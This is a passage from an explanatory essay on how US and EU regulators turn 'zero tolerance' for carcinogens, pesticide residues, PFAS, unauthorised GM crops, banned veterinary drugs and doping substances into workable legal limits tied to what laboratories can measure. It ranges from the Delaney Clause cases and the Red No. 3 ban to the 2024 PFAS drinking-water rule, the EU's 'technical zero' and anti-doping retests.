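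In *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), Glenn Scott argued that the Delaney Clause forbade any colour containing a carcinogenic impurity. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the FDA. It found it reasonable to apply the Clause only to the colour as a whole, because Congress had listed impurities among the things to consider under the general safety provision but had not mentioned them in the Clause.

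| Substance | Highest estimate of lifetime cancer risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion | Banned |
| p-toluidine in Green No. 5 | 1 in 30 million | Allowed |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million | Banned |
| Untested packaging chemical at 0.5 ppb of the diet | Probably below 1 in 1 million | Exempt |

The impurity's estimated risk was more than 600 times that of the orange dye. The difference in treatment follows the wording of the law, but it makes little sense as a way of protecting health.

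Whether the Clause applies also depends on how sensitive animal tests are. If p-toluidine, an impurity in Green No. 5, has no safe dose, the dye must carry some cancer risk too, as the D.C. Circuit recognised. The FDA explained that impurities could be present at levels "too low to trigger a response in conventional test systems". A test on more rats, or at higher doses, might find that the whole dye causes cancer. The Clause would then apply even though neither the dye nor anyone's exposure to it had changed.

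### Pesticides in raisins

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried the trivial-risk argument with pesticides, where the case for an exception was stronger. For raw crops, officials weighed a pesticide's risks against its benefits and could permit a residue even if it caused cancer. That permission also covered processed food, as long as the residue's concentration stayed within the raw-crop limit. If processing raised the concentration above that limit, the law treated the residue as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied.

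Suppose the limit for a carcinogenic fungicide on grapes is 10 ppm and some grapes contain 8 ppm. Juice with 8 ppm is legal. But if drying the grapes concentrates the fungicide fourfold, the raisins contain 32 ppm and the fungicide in them is an illegal additive, however small the risk from eating a few raisins.

The National Research Council found little sign that Congress had noticed this anomaly in 1958. Members tended to see pesticides as necessary and many food additives as optional. The House committee added the Delaney Clause too late for anyone to examine how the two sets of rules would work together.

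In 1988 the EPA announced that it would allow such residues if the cancer risk was trivial. It applied the policy to four pesticides, including benomyl and mancozeb on raisins. The Ninth Circuit rejected the policy in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) for much the same reasons given in *Public Citizen*. The EPA argued that Congress had never meant to be so rigid about pesticides, but the court pointed out that Aramite, which had prompted Delaney to propose the Clause, was a pesticide. Congress had also amended the law several times without changing the agencies' strict reading of the Clause.

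The EPA cited the National Research Council's finding that the rules might ban some pesticides while permitting more dangerous ones that didn't become concentrated in processing. The court didn't dispute this, but said that changing the law was a matter for Congress.

The ruling also threatened pesticides on raw crops. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, explained that under another EPA policy, a pesticide that could not get a limit for processed food also had to lose its limit for the raw crop. A fungicide could therefore become illegal on fresh grapes because drying them into raisins concentrated its residue.

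The Food Quality Protection Act, which Congress passed in July 1996, took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. Residues in raw and processed food now have to meet the same standard, a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result from people's total exposure to the residue. Officials can permit a carcinogenic residue if they judge the risk small enough. But the Act also tightened the law by sharply limiting their power to excuse a larger risk because a pesticide was useful.

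### Red No. 3

The 1996 Act left the Clause in force for other additives and for colours. In October 2018 the FDA revoked its approval of a group of synthetic flavourings because they had caused cancer in animals. It said the Clause required this "regardless of the probability, or risk, of cancer" to people who ate them.

Red No. 3, a dye used in foods and medicines, caused thyroid tumours in rats, but possibly only by disturbing their hormones, in which case smaller doses might cause none. In 1987 the *Public Citizen* court declined to say whether the Clause would apply, because the FDA was still investigating. In 1990, because of the rat tumours, the agency ended the dye's use in cosmetics and in medicines applied to the skin. A separate approval from 1969 still covered food and swallowed medicines, and the FDA left it in place for another 35 years.

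The Center for Science in the Public Interest and other petitioners asked the FDA to revoke that approval. The agency granted the request in an order published in the Federal Register on January 16, 2025, because the dye can cause cancer in male rats "through a rat specific hormonal mechanism". The FDA considered the tumours "of limited relevance to humans", according to the order as quoted in *In Waning Days of the Current Administration, FDA Announces Red No. 3*, by the law firm Akin. The agency said it was acting "as a matter of law".

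The ban on Red No. 3 goes further than the ban on Orange No. 17. For Orange No. 17, scientists had estimated a tiny risk to people by assuming that people would respond much as the animals did. For Red No. 3, the FDA had evidence that the process behind the tumours was specific to rats, so the risk to people might be zero. But the Clause covers any additive that causes cancer "in man or animal", so tumours in rats were enough for it to apply.

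Supporters of the ban can reply that "limited relevance" still means some relevance, and that consumers lose little when a dye is banned. Those may be good reasons for Congress to keep a strict rule for colours, but they aren't evidence that the dye had harmed anyone.

The order gives manufacturers until January 15, 2027 to stop using Red No. 3 in food and until January 18, 2028 to stop using it in swallowed medicines. It was put on hold for a time by an objection that the dye was neither a colour additive nor a food additive when used in tracers, which add colour during quality testing. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the FDA replied that the dye in a tracer was a colour additive because its purpose was to add colour, and that it would otherwise be a food additive because it was added intentionally. The FDA rejected the objection, which ended the delay and confirmed both dates.

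## A health goal of zero and a legal limit at what laboratories can measure

Unlike a food manufacturer, which can stop using Red No. 3, a town has to keep supplying water even if its river contains a trace of a carcinogen. US drinking-water law therefore uses two numbers for most regulated contaminants, an unenforced health goal and a legal limit that utilities have to meet. For many carcinogens the goal is zero, and the limit is the smallest amount that ordinary laboratories can reliably measure.

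The Safe Drinking Water Act's section in the U.S. Code, *National drinking water regulations*, requires the EPA to set the health goal at a level with "no known or anticipated adverse effects" on health and an adequate margin of safety. The legal limit must be as close to that goal as feasible.

The EPA sets the goal at zero for a known or likely human carcinogen if the risk is proportional to the dose at low concentrations, or if there is too little information to identify a safe dose. This policy allows more consideration of evidence than the Delaney Clause does, because the EPA could set a goal above zero if scientists showed that a carcinogen was harmless below a certain dose.

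### What counts as feasible

A limit is feasible if utilities can remove enough of the contaminant and laboratories can check that they have done so. For removal, the Act refers to the best treatment available under field conditions, "taking cost into consideration", which the EPA interprets as a cost that large metropolitan utilities can reasonably afford. If there is no practical way to measure a contaminant, the agency can require a form of treatment instead of setting a numerical limit.

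The EPA describes what laboratories can measure with the practical quantitation level (PQL), the lowest concentration they can routinely measure within set limits of precision and accuracy using approved methods. According to EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024), when the health goal is zero and treatment is affordable, the agency typically sets the legal limit at the PQL. When the goal is above the PQL, the legal limit is generally the same as the goal.

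In 1987 the EPA set limits at the PQL for five industrial chemicals. The limit was 2 ppb for vinyl chloride, used to make PVC plastic, and 5 ppb for benzene and three solvents. In the early 1990s the agency did the same for dioxin, PCBs and several others. Some commenters predicted trouble because the limits left no margin above what laboratories could measure, but the EPA says that utilities have met them.

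Arsenic also has a health goal of zero, but its legal limit was determined by cost. Laboratories could reliably measure arsenic at 3 ppb, and the EPA considered that level feasible. But in January 2001 it set the limit at 10 ppb, because it judged that the benefits of going down to 3 ppb didn't justify the cost. Congress had amended the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996 to let the EPA set a limit on that basis. Better arsenic tests wouldn't change a limit set this way.

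Unlike the Delaney Clause, the Act also lets the EPA relax a limit if the treatment needed to meet it would make the water more dangerous in another way, for example by adding other contaminants.

### From many laboratories to one number

The EPA based its PQLs for PFAS on a study of many laboratories. PFAS are a family of thousands of durable industrial chemicals used in products such as stain repellents and firefighting foams. For each laboratory, the agency's statistical procedure finds the lowest concentration at which a future measurement will, with 99% confidence, fall between 50% and 150% of the true amount. At 4 ppt, for example, the reading should be between 2 and 6 ppt.

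This is a fairly loose standard. If the errors follow a bell-shaped curve, it allows a standard deviation of about 19% of the true amount, nearly twice the 10% in Currie's usual limit of quantitation.

The agency then estimates, with 95% confidence, a level that at least 75% of laboratories could achieve. Suppose ten laboratories can reliably measure a chemical down to 2 ppt on average, and their individual levels follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 ppt. Three-quarters of such laboratories should be able to measure down to about 2.5 ppt. Because ten laboratories are a small sample, the 95% confidence requirement raises the figure to 3.2 ppt. With only five laboratories and the same average and scatter, it would be 3.7 ppt.

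The PQL is well above the detection limit of a good laboratory because it is set for measuring a contaminant rather than only detecting it, most laboratories have to be able to achieve it, and it includes a margin for the uncertainty of the study. The EPA says that detection limits for older organic contaminants are often a tenth of the PQL.

### Four parts per trillion

PFOA and PFOS are two PFAS that persist in the environment and build up in the human body. In April 2024 the EPA set a health goal of zero and a legal limit of 4.0 parts per trillion for each.

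The goal of zero rests on evidence about cancer. For PFOA, the EPA cited kidney and testicular cancer in people and several types of tumour in rats. For PFOS, the agency called the human evidence "mixed but plausible" and relied more on tumours in rats. An earlier draft had called the evidence on PFOS only "suggestive". The agency raised the classification to "likely" after its scientific advisers asked for a fuller explanation, and critics complained that nobody had peer-reviewed the change. Some also argued that the rat tumours arose through a process that doesn't matter in people. The EPA replied that several processes might be involved and that some could also affect people.

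The EPA based the limit on laboratory data. In studies carried out between 2017 and 2019 to prepare for a national survey of unregulated contaminants, the agency's procedure gave a level of 4 ppt for both chemicals. Every laboratory the EPA approved for the survey could measure both at 4 ppt or below. Activated carbon and other treatment methods could also reduce the chemicals in water to 4 ppt or lower, so treatment wasn't the obstacle to a lower limit.

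If the EPA had used the same reasoning a decade earlier, its limits would have been much higher. The equivalent levels in its 2012–2016 survey were 20 ppt for PFOA and 40 ppt for PFOS, so water with 15 ppt of each would have been legal. That water contains almost four times the 2024 limit for each chemical.

The 4.0 ppt limit is therefore not a safe dose. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, water with 3.9 ppt carries 95% of the risk of water with 4.1 ppt. For harms other than cancer, the EPA calculated several possible reference doses (daily amounts it considers free of appreciable risk) for the two chemicals, ranging from 0.03 to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of water a day would reach these doses at 1 to 7 ppt, not counting any PFAS from food. The limit falls within that range, but the agency didn't derive it from these doses.

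The EPA starts from what laboratories can measure and accepts whatever risk remains at that level, so two carcinogens at their legal limits may pose very different risks. The FDA's rules for animal drugs work in the opposite order, starting from an acceptable cancer risk. The EPA's method has the advantage of not requiring extrapolation from high doses to set the limit. It also makes the compromise visible, because the published rule lists the goal of zero next to the limit.

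### Is it worth the cost?

The 2024 rule also covers four other PFAS. The EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost $1,548.64 million a year and bring benefits of $1,549.40 million, including 9,614 fewer deaths and 29,858 fewer illnesses over the following decades.

The difference of $0.76 million is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The EPA thought treating water for three of the less common PFAS would add about 5% to the costs, which would put them some $77 million a year above the benefits. If utilities had to dispose of used filters as hazardous waste, costs would rise by another 7%. But the EPA also left out benefits it couldn't express in money, such as less damage to the immune system. The Act requires the agency to count these, and it concluded that the benefits justified the costs.

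So the case for the rule depends on how much weight one gives to unquantified benefits. If the agency had given them less weight, it might have chosen a higher limit for PFOA and PFOS, as it did for arsenic. It had asked for comments on 5 and 10 ppt. Choosing between 4 and 10 ppt requires knowing what the last 6 ppt of reduction costs and how many illnesses it prevents, but the totals only compare the rule with having no rule.

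### Too low to manage, or too high to protect

Many utilities objected that a limit at the PQL leaves them no safety margin. Utilities normally aim below a limit to avoid accidental violations, and the EPA expected those installing treatment to aim for 80% of the limit, or 3.2 ppt. The agency says measurements in that range are too imprecise to use in deciding whether a utility has broken the law.

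The EPA replied that utilities could still use such readings as a warning, for instance to replace a filter. It also pointed out that the rule applies to the average of a year's results, and that any result below 4.0 ppt counts as zero. This second concession can be large, as two invented towns with quarterly tests for PFOA show:

| | Quarterly results (ppt) | Ordinary average | Average under the rule | Verdict |
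|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 12, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 | Complies |
| Town B | 4.2, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Violates |

People in Town A drink more PFOA over the year, but only Town B breaks the rule. Counting low results as zero protects utilities from expensive decisions based on poor measurements. It also discards information, since a reading of 3.9 ppt is much stronger evidence that the water contains about 4 ppt than that it contains none.

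The EPA does use low readings for other purposes. A utility can test every three years if all its results are below 2.0 ppt, but must test more often if they are higher. A result of 2.0 ppt or more also counts as a detection in the utility's annual report to customers. Customers could therefore read that their water contains 3 ppt of PFOA, even though that result counts as zero towards the legal limit. The EPA first proposed a threshold of 1.3 ppt, but raised it after many commenters said laboratories would struggle to measure so little.

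Some commenters also doubted that there were enough laboratories to do the testing. The EPA had 53 in its approval programme, compared with 21 for the earlier survey, and found another 25 with suitable certification elsewhere. It expected more to enter the market once utilities had to pay for tests.

Commenters concerned about health wanted a stricter limit, because some laboratories could already measure less than 4 ppt. Some asked for a limit of zero. The EPA answered that the commenters hadn't shown that 75% of laboratories could reliably measure a lower amount. This reply is sound for a limit of zero, which no laboratory could verify.

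The rest of the evidence is weaker. When laboratories applied to take part in the later survey, 47 of the 53 (89%) confirmed that they could report results at 2 ppt or less with one of the approved methods. The EPA cited this as evidence that laboratories could provide useful screening results, but not as a reason to lower the PQL. These checks didn't use the calculation that produced the 4 ppt figure, so they don't prove that 2 ppt is feasible, though they suggest that a new study might support a limit below 4.0 ppt.

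### The PFAS limits at the end of 2026

For three of the other PFAS (PFHxS, PFNA and GenX), the EPA thought it could identify an amount without appreciable risk. It set both the goal and the limit for each at 10 ppt. Laboratories can already measure 10 ppt, so better testing would give no reason to lower these limits.

| Contaminant | Health goal | Legal limit | What determined the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
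| Vinyl chloride (1987) | 0 | 2 ppb | Measurement |
| Arsenic (2001) | 0 | 10 ppb | Cost |
| PFOA, PFOS (2024) | 0 | 4.0 ppt each | Measurement |
| PFHxS, PFNA, GenX (2024) | 10 ppt each | 10 ppt each | The health goal |

The rule also limits mixtures of these three and a fourth chemical, PFBS. A utility divides the amount of each chemical by its health-based level, which is 10 ppt for the first three and 2,000 ppt for PFBS, and adds the results. The total, rounded to a whole number, must not exceed 1. Water with 8 ppt of PFHxS and 8 ppt of PFNA meets both individual limits but fails the mixture limit, because its total is 1.6, which rounds to 2.

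Utilities and industry groups challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit (*American Water Works Association v. EPA*). In May 2025, under a new administration, the EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but delay the deadline for meeting them from 2029 to 2031. It also said it would withdraw the standards for the other four chemicals.

The agency first asked the court to remove those standards, arguing that it had not followed the Act's public comment procedure when it issued them. The court refused in January 2026 because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. In March the court refused to put that part of the case on hold while the EPA wrote new rules. It heard oral argument on September 18.

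On May 18, 2026, the EPA proposed to make both changes by regulation. Under EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026), utilities would have to request the extra two years. The agency said that many needed more time to test their water, build treatment plants and find the money. Jones (2026) reported in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* that the agency had finalised neither proposal by November 21. All the 2024 limits therefore remained law, with a deadline of April 2029.

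### Tightening by decision

The legal limit for PFOA does not fall automatically when detection methods improve, which avoids the problem of the vanishing zero. If laboratories learn to measure PFOA at 1 ppt next year, the limit will still be 4.0 ppt. The EPA must review each drinking-water standard at least every six years and revise it "as appropriate". To lower a limit, it must propose a new rule, invite comments and publish another comparison of costs and benefits. Utilities then normally get three years to comply, and up to two more if they need to build something.

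The disadvantage is that the agency may leave a limit unchanged long after the original reason for it no longer applies. In its second review, in 2010, the EPA concluded that laboratories could measure two carcinogenic solvents, trichloroethylene and tetrachloroethylene, well below their limits of 5 ppb. It named both as candidates for stricter limits, but fourteen years later neither limit had changed. The agency finished its fourth review in July 2024 and identified no additional standards to revise, according to EPA's *Six-Year Review 4 of Drinking Water Standards*.

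A lower PQL isn't always a good reason to tighten a limit. If hardly any water contains between 1 and 5 ppb of a chemical, a limit of 1 ppb would add paperwork and protect almost nobody. But the EPA had originally set the trichloroethylene limit at the PQL, and had decided that a revision was worth pursuing.

Under the U.S. Code, each revision of a limit must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection" of people's health. The EPA could probably raise a limit if new research showed that the higher amount was just as safe, but not because treatment proved expensive or laboratories struggled to measure the lower amount. This rule protects the public against a later administration that cares less about clean water. It may also make officials hesitate to tighten a limit, because a mistake would be hard to undo.

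The plan to withdraw the standards for the four other PFAS will test how far this protection goes. The Act restricts revisions, but the EPA argues that it never issued these standards properly. If courts accept that argument, a future administration could remove a limit it had no power to relax by citing a flaw in how the limit was issued.

The next six-year review is due in July 2030, according to the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA 2024). Even if the EPA issued a stricter limit for PFOA that same month, utilities would normally have until July 2033 to meet it.

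## Setting a floor for the test itself: unapproved GM crops and banned drugs in EU imports

The European Union has tried to make some of its bans as stable as the EPA's limit for PFOA, which changes only when the agency writes a new rule. The permitted amount stays at zero, but a separate rule sets either the smallest amount that every official laboratory must be able to detect or the amount at which inspectors must act. A laboratory then can't make the ban stricter just by buying a better instrument.

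### Rice in 2006, soy in 2009

EU law bans a genetically modified (GM) crop from food and feed until the EU has assessed and authorised it. Each authorisation covers an "event", a particular piece of DNA inserted at one place in a plant's genome. Before authorisation, the permitted amount is zero. As with some US zero tolerances for pesticides, the zero reflects missing evidence of safety rather than a known danger. But while the EU is still considering a crop, farmers elsewhere are often already planting it with their own regulators' approval. Grain from many farms passes through the same silos and ships, so traces of the new crop get into other cargoes.

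LL601, a herbicide-resistant rice, was a harder case because no country had approved it at the time. Bayer had grown it in field trials but never sold it. In August 2006 US officials announced that it had turned up in ordinary long-grain rice, at about six grains in 10,000. Within days the EU demanded proof that each shipment of American long-grain rice was free of LL601. European rice millers tested 162 samples and found it in 33. US regulators saw no danger to health and cleared LL601 for planting in November 2006. In a 2007 report for Greenpeace, which campaigns against GM crops, the consultant Neal Blue put the worldwide cost at between $741 million and $1.285 billion. The range is plausible despite the report's sponsor, since Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay American rice farmers up to $750 million.

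In 2009 European ports refused about 200,000 tonnes of American soy. The soy itself was legal, but the cargoes contained dust from two GM maizes that the EU had not yet authorised. At roughly $400 a tonne, the soy was worth about $80 million, although its owners could sell it elsewhere. It was less than 1% of the EU's annual soy imports. Feed makers worried more that traders would stop sending soy to Europe if a little dust could get a whole shipload refused. The EU authorised both maizes before the end of the year, so the same cargoes would have been legal a few months later.

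### Counting copies of DNA

Laboratories use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of DNA, to detect GM crops. To identify one event, they choose a stretch that spans the join between the inserted DNA and the plant's own. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, and a fluorescent dye shows when there are enough copies to detect. A sample with a thousandth as much of the event needs about ten more cycles, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. When testing maize, the laboratory also copies a gene that every maize plant has and compares the two counts to work out what share of the maize is modified.

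This ratio becomes unreliable at low levels because the test starts with few copies of the event. A typical test might use 100 nanograms of maize DNA, which contains about 37,000 copies of the maize genome. If 0.1% of them carry the event, the tube starts with about 37 copies, and chance makes that number vary by about six, or 16%. At 0.01%, the tube starts with about four copies, and the number varies by about half.

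The EU states its limit as a percentage by mass, which can differ from the percentage by copies. A hybrid maize grain that inherited the insert from only one parent carries it in about half of its genome copies, so 0.1% by mass appears as about 0.05% by copies. The choice of denominator can change the result far more. If maize dust makes up 0.5% of a soy cargo and a fifth of the dust comes from an unauthorised event, the event is 20% of the maize but only 0.1% of the cargo.

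### The technical zero

Before 2011, official laboratories in different EU countries sampled cargoes differently and interpreted the results by different rules, so a product could pass in one port and fail in another. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 619/2011* (2011) gave them common methods for animal feed and set a "minimum required performance limit" (MRPL) of 0.1% by mass. An MRPL is the lowest amount that official laboratories must reliably detect and confirm, similar to the minimum required performance level in sport. The European Commission chose 0.1% because it was the lowest level at which different official laboratories got similar enough results.

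Feed breaks the law only if the result is at or above 0.1% after allowing for measurement uncertainty. If a laboratory measures 0.13% with an uncertainty of 0.04 percentage points, the feed passes, because the true figure may be 0.09%.

The concession covers a GM crop if a country outside the EU has authorised it and an EU application has been pending for more than three months, or if its EU authorisation has expired. There must also be a validated test and a certified reference sample for calibrating laboratory instruments. A pending crop doesn't qualify if the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has identified a possible danger to health or the environment at levels below 0.1%. According to an EU presentation published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, 16 GM events were eligible at the time. LL601 would not have qualified in 2006, even in feed, because no country had yet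 authorised it.

On its website, the European Commission calls 0.1% a "technical zero" and presents the regulation as a way of applying zero tolerance uniformly. The president of FEFAC, the European feed makers' association, welcomed "an analytical definition of the 'zero' level" in a statement carried by eFeedLink's *Feed association welcomes EU decision on trace amounts of GM materials* (2011), and the association denied that the policy had become weaker. Campaigners and consumer groups thought it had, and accused the EU of giving in to lobbying by the GM industry, according to a news report republished as GMWatch's *EU allows unapproved GM material in feed imports*.

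The campaigners were right that the technical zero is a small tolerance. The regulation requires authorities to record findings below 0.1% and report them every year. The version of the European Commission's text still in force in Britain requires them to report repeated findings over three months without delay. These duties make sense only if laboratories can detect less than 0.1%. But FEFAC was right that someone had to define zero, and before 2011 the definition depended on which laboratory tested the cargo.

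The Commission limited the rule to feed because most imported commodities likely to contain GM material go to animals, so the feed trade was more exposed to disruption. This commercial reason doesn't show that a 0.05% trace of a GM maize awaiting approval is more dangerous in food than in feed. A miller who imports maize for both purposes can have a cargo that is legal as feed but illegal as food.

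Exporting countries wanted the threshold too, but it solved only part of their problem. If farmers plant a new maize widely before the EU authorises it, cargoes may soon contain more than 0.1% of it. FEFAC's president expected the mismatch in approvals to "remain serious threat to supplies", according to agribusiness.hu's *EU allows unauthorised GM material in animal feed imports*.

### Chloramphenicol and nitrofurans

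The EU had already set minimum performance limits for banned animal drugs. In 2001 European laboratories found chloramphenicol in shrimp from Asia. Food Safety Magazine's *Regulating the Low-Level Presence of Chemicals in Foods* (2014), by the Dutch academic Jaap Hanekamp, reports concentrations of 1 to 10 ppb in imported shrimp. The EU closed its borders to fish products, mainly shrimp, from the countries concerned, and some member states destroyed the food.

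Nitrofurans, another group of antibiotics, had gone undetected for a different reason. They disappear from an animal's body within hours, so even a sensitive test for the drugs themselves rarely found them. But some of their breakdown products attach to proteins and remain in the meat for weeks. Chemists began to look for these with tandem mass spectrometry around 2000, and in 2002 European authorities found them in shrimp and poultry from Thailand and poultry from Brazil. The EU had banned nitrofurans in the 1990s because of concerns about cancer. The findings showed that farmers were still using them, which would have been worth knowing even if the amounts in the meat were harmless.

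In 2003 the Commission set minimum performance limits of 0.3 ppb for chloramphenicol and 1 ppb for each nitrofuran breakdown product. At first these limits specified only how sensitive a laboratory's tests had to be. A laboratory that detected 0.05 ppb of chloramphenicol could still report a violation, so the best-equipped ports remained the strictest.

In 2005 the Commission made the same figures action levels for imports. Food at or above the figure was illegal. Importers could sell food below it, but authorities had to record the finding and investigate if it kept recurring. The ban therefore no longer depended on the performance of individual laboratories. The shrimp of 2001 would still have been illegal, since even 1 ppb is more than three times the action level.

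### Lowering the action levels

The Commission replaced these figures in Regulation 2019/1871 with "reference points for action", which apply to food from inside and outside the EU. The new values took effect on November 28, 2022. They also cover malachite green, a dye that fish farmers have used against fungus and parasites.

| Substance | Old limit | New reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Chloramphenicol | 0.3 ppb | 0.15 ppb |
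| Each nitrofuran breakdown product | 1 ppb | 0.5 ppb |
| Malachite green and its main breakdown product, combined | 2 ppb | 0.5 ppb |

Shrimp with 0.2 ppb of chloramphenicol were therefore legal to sell in the EU in October 2022 and illegal in December. The risk from eating them had not changed. In 2014 EFSA judged that a diet in which all animal foods, and some others, contained 0.3 ppb was unlikely to damage the blood, liver or fertility, though it lacked the data to assess the risk of cancer. EU law requires the Commission to review the reference points regularly, taking account of new safety data, the results of investigations and technological progress. If laboratories keep improving, the reference points can keep falling. Hanekamp complained that in EU policy "detectability still trumps toxicological relevance".

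This repeats the vanishing zero, but in slower and smaller steps. The figure for chloramphenicol took nearly two decades to fall by half, and it is still 150 times the amount that Phenomenex says its method can measure. Exporters had three years' notice of the change, and the same figure applies at every port.

Another reason to lower the reference points, unrelated to dose, is that a residue of a banned drug is evidence that a farmer used it. If the residue halves every week, halving the reference point lets inspectors catch a farmer who stopped treatment a week earlier. At that rate, cutting it to a quarter, as the Commission did for malachite green, lets them catch one who stopped two weeks earlier.

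That argument works only if the residue comes from the drug. Soil bacteria make chloramphenicol, and researchers have found it in herbs and grass that animals eat. Inspectors look for nitrofurazone, one of the nitrofurans, by testing for its breakdown product semicarbazide. Hanekamp cites a study that found semicarbazide in the shells of prawns raised without the drug. The 2019 regulation makes an exception for crayfish, where semicarbazide counts only if authorities have established illegal use in some other way.

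Suppose that ten of 1,000 shipments come from farms that used a banned drug. At the old level, eight of these fail, along with two shipments that contain only natural traces. At half that level, all ten fail, along with 12 that contain only natural traces. Inspectors catch two more offenders, but most of the shipments that fail now come from farms that didn't use the drug. These numbers are invented, and the real ones will differ for each drug and food. The Commission needs the real numbers to justify another reduction, and evidence that laboratories can measure smaller amounts isn't enough.

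The technical zero for feed is not linked to better instruments in this way. Under the 2011 regulation, the rules should change if new developments require it, with particular attention to effects on the EU market and on food and feed businesses.

### A ban that no laboratory can check

A minimum performance limit is useful only if a test exists, and no test can show a violation for some gene-edited plants. Breeders can now change a single letter of a plant's DNA at a chosen place (targeted mutagenesis), or insert a gene from the same species or from one that can cross with it (cisgenesis). The EU groups both under "new genomic techniques". In 2018 its Court of Justice ruled that plants from new mutagenesis techniques fall under the GMO laws, so any amount of an unauthorised plant of this kind is illegal.

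A laboratory can often find a changed DNA letter if it knows which one to look for. But the same change can arise through natural mutation or ordinary breeding, and the DNA then looks identical. *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by targeted mutagenesis* (2023), a report by ENGL, the EU's network of GMO laboratories, concluded that tracing all products of targeted mutagenesis by testing was not feasible.

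The ban then burdens compliant companies the most. To get a GM crop authorised, a developer must supply a method for detecting, identifying and quantifying it. Hubar-Kołodziejczyk and Purnhagen, in *Regulatory requirements for the identification, detection and quantification of gene-edited products*, argue that the lack of reliable methods hinders authorisation while gene-edited products go undetected on the market. Inspectors can still examine breeding records and seed contracts, but these are hard to check for a bulk cargo from a country that doesn't track gene-edited crops.

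On June 17, 2026 the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The regulation limits the number and size of the changes they may contain and excludes from this category plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide. Once officials have confirmed that a plant belongs to category 1, the GMO laws no longer apply to it. All other plants made with these techniques belong to category 2 and still need authorisation.

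A developer who says that no method can identify and quantify a category 2 plant may ask for adapted testing requirements. For food and feed, the EU's reference laboratory must then judge whether the claim is justified and publish its assessment. This removes the deadlock over authorisation, but the EU may authorise some plants it can't reliably identify in a cargo.

Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, but an accidental or technically unavoidable trace doesn't break the organic rules. Because the rule covers what farmers use, records can support a claim of compliance even when a laboratory test can't. Seed sellers must label category 1 seed "NGT-1" and give the plant's identification number, which anyone can look up in a public database. This labelling duty doesn't apply to food made from the plants.

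A coalition of 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents accused the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The lack of a test is a weak argument against labelling the food, since the EU already relies on paperwork for organic labels. The better argument against labelling is that category 1 plants are equivalent to conventional ones and carry comparable risks, though this will not satisfy shoppers who object to the technique itself.

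Detection may also improve. In 2026 the Belgian molecular biologist Marie-Alice Fraiture described a "genetic fingerprint" that combines the edit with other features of a plant's genome. According to *Detection methods*, by VLOG, a German association for GMO-free food, this fingerprint can identify individual gene-edited lines unambiguously. But laboratories need detailed sequence data for each line, and developers of category 1 plants can ask the authorities to keep such data confidential. Once breeders cross an edited plant with other varieties, the rest of the genome changes and the fingerprint may no longer match.

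If such methods become routine, they could make the rules for category 2 plants much easier to enforce. They will not make category 1 plants illegal, because the new law defines those plants by the changes they contain.

The regulation came into force on July 16, 2026 but doesn't apply until July 17, 2028, and the European Commission still has to adopt the detailed rules for implementing it. Until the regulation applies, the old GMO laws cover both categories. A tomato with one edited DNA letter therefore remains illegal in the EU without authorisation, even if no laboratory can tell it from a natural mutant.

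## Applying a new test to an old sample: anti-doping

People have eaten the old shipments of shrimp by the time laboratories can detect smaller amounts of a drug. But an Olympic athlete's urine can stay in a freezer for ten years, so a laboratory can test it with methods that didn't exist when the athlete gave the sample. Retests of samples from the 2012 London Games caught dozens of steroid users. One retest led to a charge against a swimmer over a trace of a drug that may have come from contaminated medicine.

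Most Olympic sports follow the rules of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, "any reported quantity" of a banned substance in a sample is a violation, unless WADA has set a limit for that substance. This is a zero-tolerance standard for most banned drugs. Earlier versions of the Code had the same rule. Lawyers call it strict liability because the athlete's intentions can affect the length of the ban but not the verdict.

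### Reopening the freezer

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) began retesting with samples from Athens 2004, according to the International Testing Agency (ITA, 2022), which took over the work in 2018. Authorities originally had eight years to bring a case. WADA's 2015 Code extended this to ten, which the legal article *Prosecuting historic doping* calls "an opportunity missed". A time limit spares athletes from explaining what they took decades ago, but it also means dopers know when they are safe. The limit was eight years for London 2012, so retesting ended in 2020. It was ten years for Rio 2016, and the time for bringing new cases ran out in August 2026.

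Retesting caught so many steroid users mainly because chemists had identified longer-lasting metabolites, the products left when the body breaks down a steroid. Older tests detected metabolites that disappear within days. The newly identified ones appear in smaller amounts but stay in the urine for weeks. Chemists had similarly found lasting traces of nitrofurans in shrimp.

Suppose one metabolite starts at 100 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) and halves every day. A test that can detect 1 ng/mL will find it for 6.6 days, and a test ten times as sensitive will find it for only 3.3 days longer. Now suppose a second metabolite starts at only 10 ng/mL but halves every five days. The more sensitive test will find that one for 33 days. An athlete who stopped taking the drug three weeks before the Games would pass the more sensitive test for the first metabolite but fail it for the second.

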